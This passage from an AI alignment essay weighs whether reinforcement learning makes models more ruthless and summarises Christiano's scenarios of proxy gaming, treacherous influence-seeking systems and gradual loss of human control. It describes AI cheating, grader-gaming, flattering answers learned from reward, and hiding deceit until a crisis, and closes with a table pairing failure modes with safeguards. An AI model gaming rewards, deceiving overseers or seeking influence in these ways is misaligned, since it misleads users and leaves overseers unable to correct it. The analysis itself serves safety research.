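If none of the new material is character training (*c* = 0) and each round replaces 1%, less than 1% of the original influence is left after 500 rounds. If a tenth of the new material is character training, its share of the influence settles at 10%. So Byrnes is right about dilution if developers train a system's character only once, and the commenter is right that they don't have to stop training it. We can't tell from the model whether a 10% share would restrain the rest. A conscience that acts only when something terrible is about to happen might need very little influence on ordinary work, but the pressure against it would be greatest when it had to act.

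### What a growing share of reinforcement learning predicts

If Byrnes is right, language models should become more ruthless as reinforcement learning accounts for more of what they do. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an introduction to AI alignment, likewise suggests that starting from human reasoning helps make current models mostly nice, and that this starting point may matter less as reinforcement learning continues.

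In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning has so far changed language models only a little. An hour of computing gives a model far less information through reinforcement learning than through imitation. He also takes the fact that models' reasoning is still fairly readable as a sign that reward has not transformed them. AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human chess and Go in 72-hour training runs, and he sees nothing comparable in language models. Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power. Byrnes had vaguely recalled that more than half of training compute went to reinforcement learning on checkable problems, but lowered this to a guess of 20% after a reader questioned it.

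A commenter objected that the amount of information may be a poor guide to risk. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for. A system's goals might take up very little space, and reinforcement learning could change them and almost nothing else. Byrnes largely agreed but noted that pretraining also teaches patterns of motivation. A model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has learned something close to a human goal.

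Gains in ability are not a good measure of changed motives either. Byrnes gives the example of a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time has a chance of success of 1 in 10 to the 20th. If training raises the figure to 95%, the chance becomes

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The model goes from never solving the problem to solving it more than a third of the time, using steps it could already take. Reward can therefore make a model much more useful without giving it a new method, let alone a new goal.

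The direct evidence is mixed. Researchers have found more cheating in models after reinforcement learning on reasoning, and o3 reasoned more about graders as its training went on. Both findings fit the prediction. Some comparisons between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol support it and others count against it, but outsiders do not know how much reinforcement learning either model had. A fair test would be to train copies of one model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, continue character training in half of them, and check which copies break rules in new situations.

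### Harm from ordinary targets

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a future in which things go badly although no system has an exotic goal:

1. Machine learning is better at achieving what people can measure than what they cannot.
2. The measures only stand in for what people want, and the two come apart when a system pursues the measure hard enough.
3. As the systems become more powerful and harder to understand, people lose the ability to notice and correct this.
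4. So people can gradually lose control of where society is going, without any machine rebelling.

Police forces might reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and investors might grow richer on paper while having less real control over anything. These are human targets, and officials and companies already game them. AI would make the gaming much more effective, possibly by methods nobody could follow.

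*What Values May an AI Learn?* explains how this could affect honesty. A chatbot that earns reward when a person judges its answers to be helpful and true could learn to say what it believes, or to say what the person will believe. Both habits require about the same comparison, between a text and somebody's beliefs, so neither is much simpler to learn. If the person is mistaken about 5% of questions, the two habits lead to different answers on those questions, and only the honest one loses reward. Over many rounds, training will favour telling people what they already think. Flattery is a common human fault, and here it would arise simply because a well-meaning judge is sometimes wrong.

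The best reply to Christiano is that people do replace bad measures. When a school drills its pupils for one exam, inspectors can set another or visit the classes. But this works only while somebody can tell independently that the measure has failed. If AI systems also wrote the inspection reports, ran the surveys and summarised the news, each could be improving its own score, and the people in charge might see only good results. Christiano's first scenario therefore depends more on how hard the systems are to understand than on their goals.

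His essay also describes a second, more sudden failure, in which training favours systems that seek influence because influence helps them score well. They cooperate until some crisis lets them stop. This is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But humans also want influence, and the scenario would work just as well if the systems had learned to want it from us.

### Human goals are not safe goals

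Superhuman methods would serve human motives such as ambition, greed and revenge as well as they would serve any others. A commenter on *Current ML systems, like LLMs, probably possess primitive agency at best* is fairly relaxed about human-like AIs that are no more powerful than people, because people have long experience of keeping one another under control. The commenter is much more worried about human-like superintelligence, because the history of autocracy suggests that giving one person far more power than everyone else nearly always ends badly. The personas that language models learn from human text include villains, so a model could acquire such motives from human writing alone.

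Even the better human motives may not be enough to make an AI safe. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers which human instincts to copy into an AI. He would leave out pleasure in an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights. Even sympathy, which seems the obvious instinct to keep, could be dangerous on its own, because a desire for people to feel good could lead a powerful optimiser to strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip.

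He would therefore add the desire for approval, which in people supports pride in being honest and respect for what others want. But he is unsure whether this would survive a great imbalance of power, and nobody has yet observed a human mind with as much power as a superintelligence might have. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence could find lies that nobody would ever catch. If it wanted admiration, it might also find altering people's brains easier than deserving their admiration. On the other hand, he notes that people sometimes try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they could hope to manipulate.

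The motives of whoever instructs the AI also matter. An AI that follows instructions faithfully would satisfy much of what Carlsmith asks for, but it would also let its owner pursue his aims with methods that no opponent could anticipate. Commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* disagreed about how bad this would be. One would not trust company heads, governments or voters with such a system. Another thought an owner would need only slightly more goodwill than malice, because improving everyone's life would take almost none of his resources, but feared what a sadist would do.

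### Failures and safeguards

The most useful safeguards depend on the combination of method and goal. Overseers can test for a wrong goal by creating situations in which it would lead to different behaviour from the intended goal, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. This works best when the system's methods are familiar, because testers can then recognise what it is doing. When the methods are unhuman but the goal is sound, the main danger is an unnoticed side effect or flawed measure. Overseers can reduce this danger by trying plans on a small scale, or by rewarding only the steps they can approve in advance, as MONA does.

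Overseers have the least evidence they can use when a system's methods and goals are both unhuman, because they can trust neither their reading of its plans nor its reasons for proposing them. Limiting what such a system can do is more useful than judging its intentions, but the limits become less reliable as the system becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build a superintelligent system of this kind, and Carlsmith also wants to avoid having to build one.

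| Method and goal | Likely failure | Safeguard that helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar method, goal that people have or intended | Ordinary mistakes, badly chosen targets, and misuse by the people in charge | Human review, independent checks on the target, and limits on who may give instructions |
| Familiar method, goal that nobody intended or no person would have | Skilled pursuit of the wrong thing in a new situation, including by theft and deceit | Tests that separate the intended goal from its rivals, and monitoring for known kinds of misconduct |
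| Unhuman method, goal that people have or intended | Side effects that nobody thought to forbid, targets met only on paper, and human ambitions that others can no longer resist | Small reversible trials, approval of each step in advance, and limits on any one person's control |
| Unhuman method, goal that nobody intended or no person would have | Loss of control by a route that nobody foresaw | Strict limits on what the system can reach, and not building more powerful versions until people can check their goals |
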